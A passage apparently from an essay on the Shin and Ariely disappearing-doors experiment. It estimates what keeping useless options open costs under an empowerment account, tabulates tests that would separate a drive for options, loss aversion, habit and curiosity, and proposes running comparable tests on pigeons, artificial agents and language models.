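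A player who wants points should go to the best room and let the other two doors vanish. Keeping both would take three of every 15 clicks and lose 15 of a possible 75 points, a fifth of the total. A player who keeps them anyway has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment instead of none, but gives up an average of 1 point per click. If empowerment is the motive, each bit must be worth at least 0.63 points per click to that player. Researchers could vary the payoffs to measure this value for each person, then check whether it stayed the same in games with more doors. A stable value would be strong evidence that empowerment is the motive, because a general dislike of waste or loss gives no reason to expect one.

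The rivals would still need separate tests:

| What might keep the doors open | Change to the game | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A drive for options | Players can bring doors back for free | Players stop visiting the poor rooms |
| Dislike of seeing things disappear | Doors close without visibly shrinking or vanishing | Players stop visiting the poor rooms |
| Habit | Players have hundreds of games in which an extra door never helps | The visits gradually stop |
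| Curiosity | The poor rooms pay varying amounts | The visits increase, then fade as players learn the pattern |

Shin and Ariely's players have already failed the first of these tests, although their rooms paid varying amounts and none was much better than the others. In a separate check, close to the second test, Shin and Ariely changed how conspicuously the doors disappeared and found no observable effect on behaviour. If dislike of loss is the motive, knowing about the loss seems to be enough.

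Pigeons could play a version with keys and grain, if they had enough practice to learn that the spare keys were useless. Researchers can control an artificial agent's whole history. They could train one group from scratch, without human text, on tasks where spare options never help, and another group on tasks where they often do. If only the second group gave up reward to keep useless options open, the habit would have come from training, but if both groups did, it would have a more general cause. Comparing a language model before and after its training on tasks would show how much of the behaviour it had already learned from human writing.
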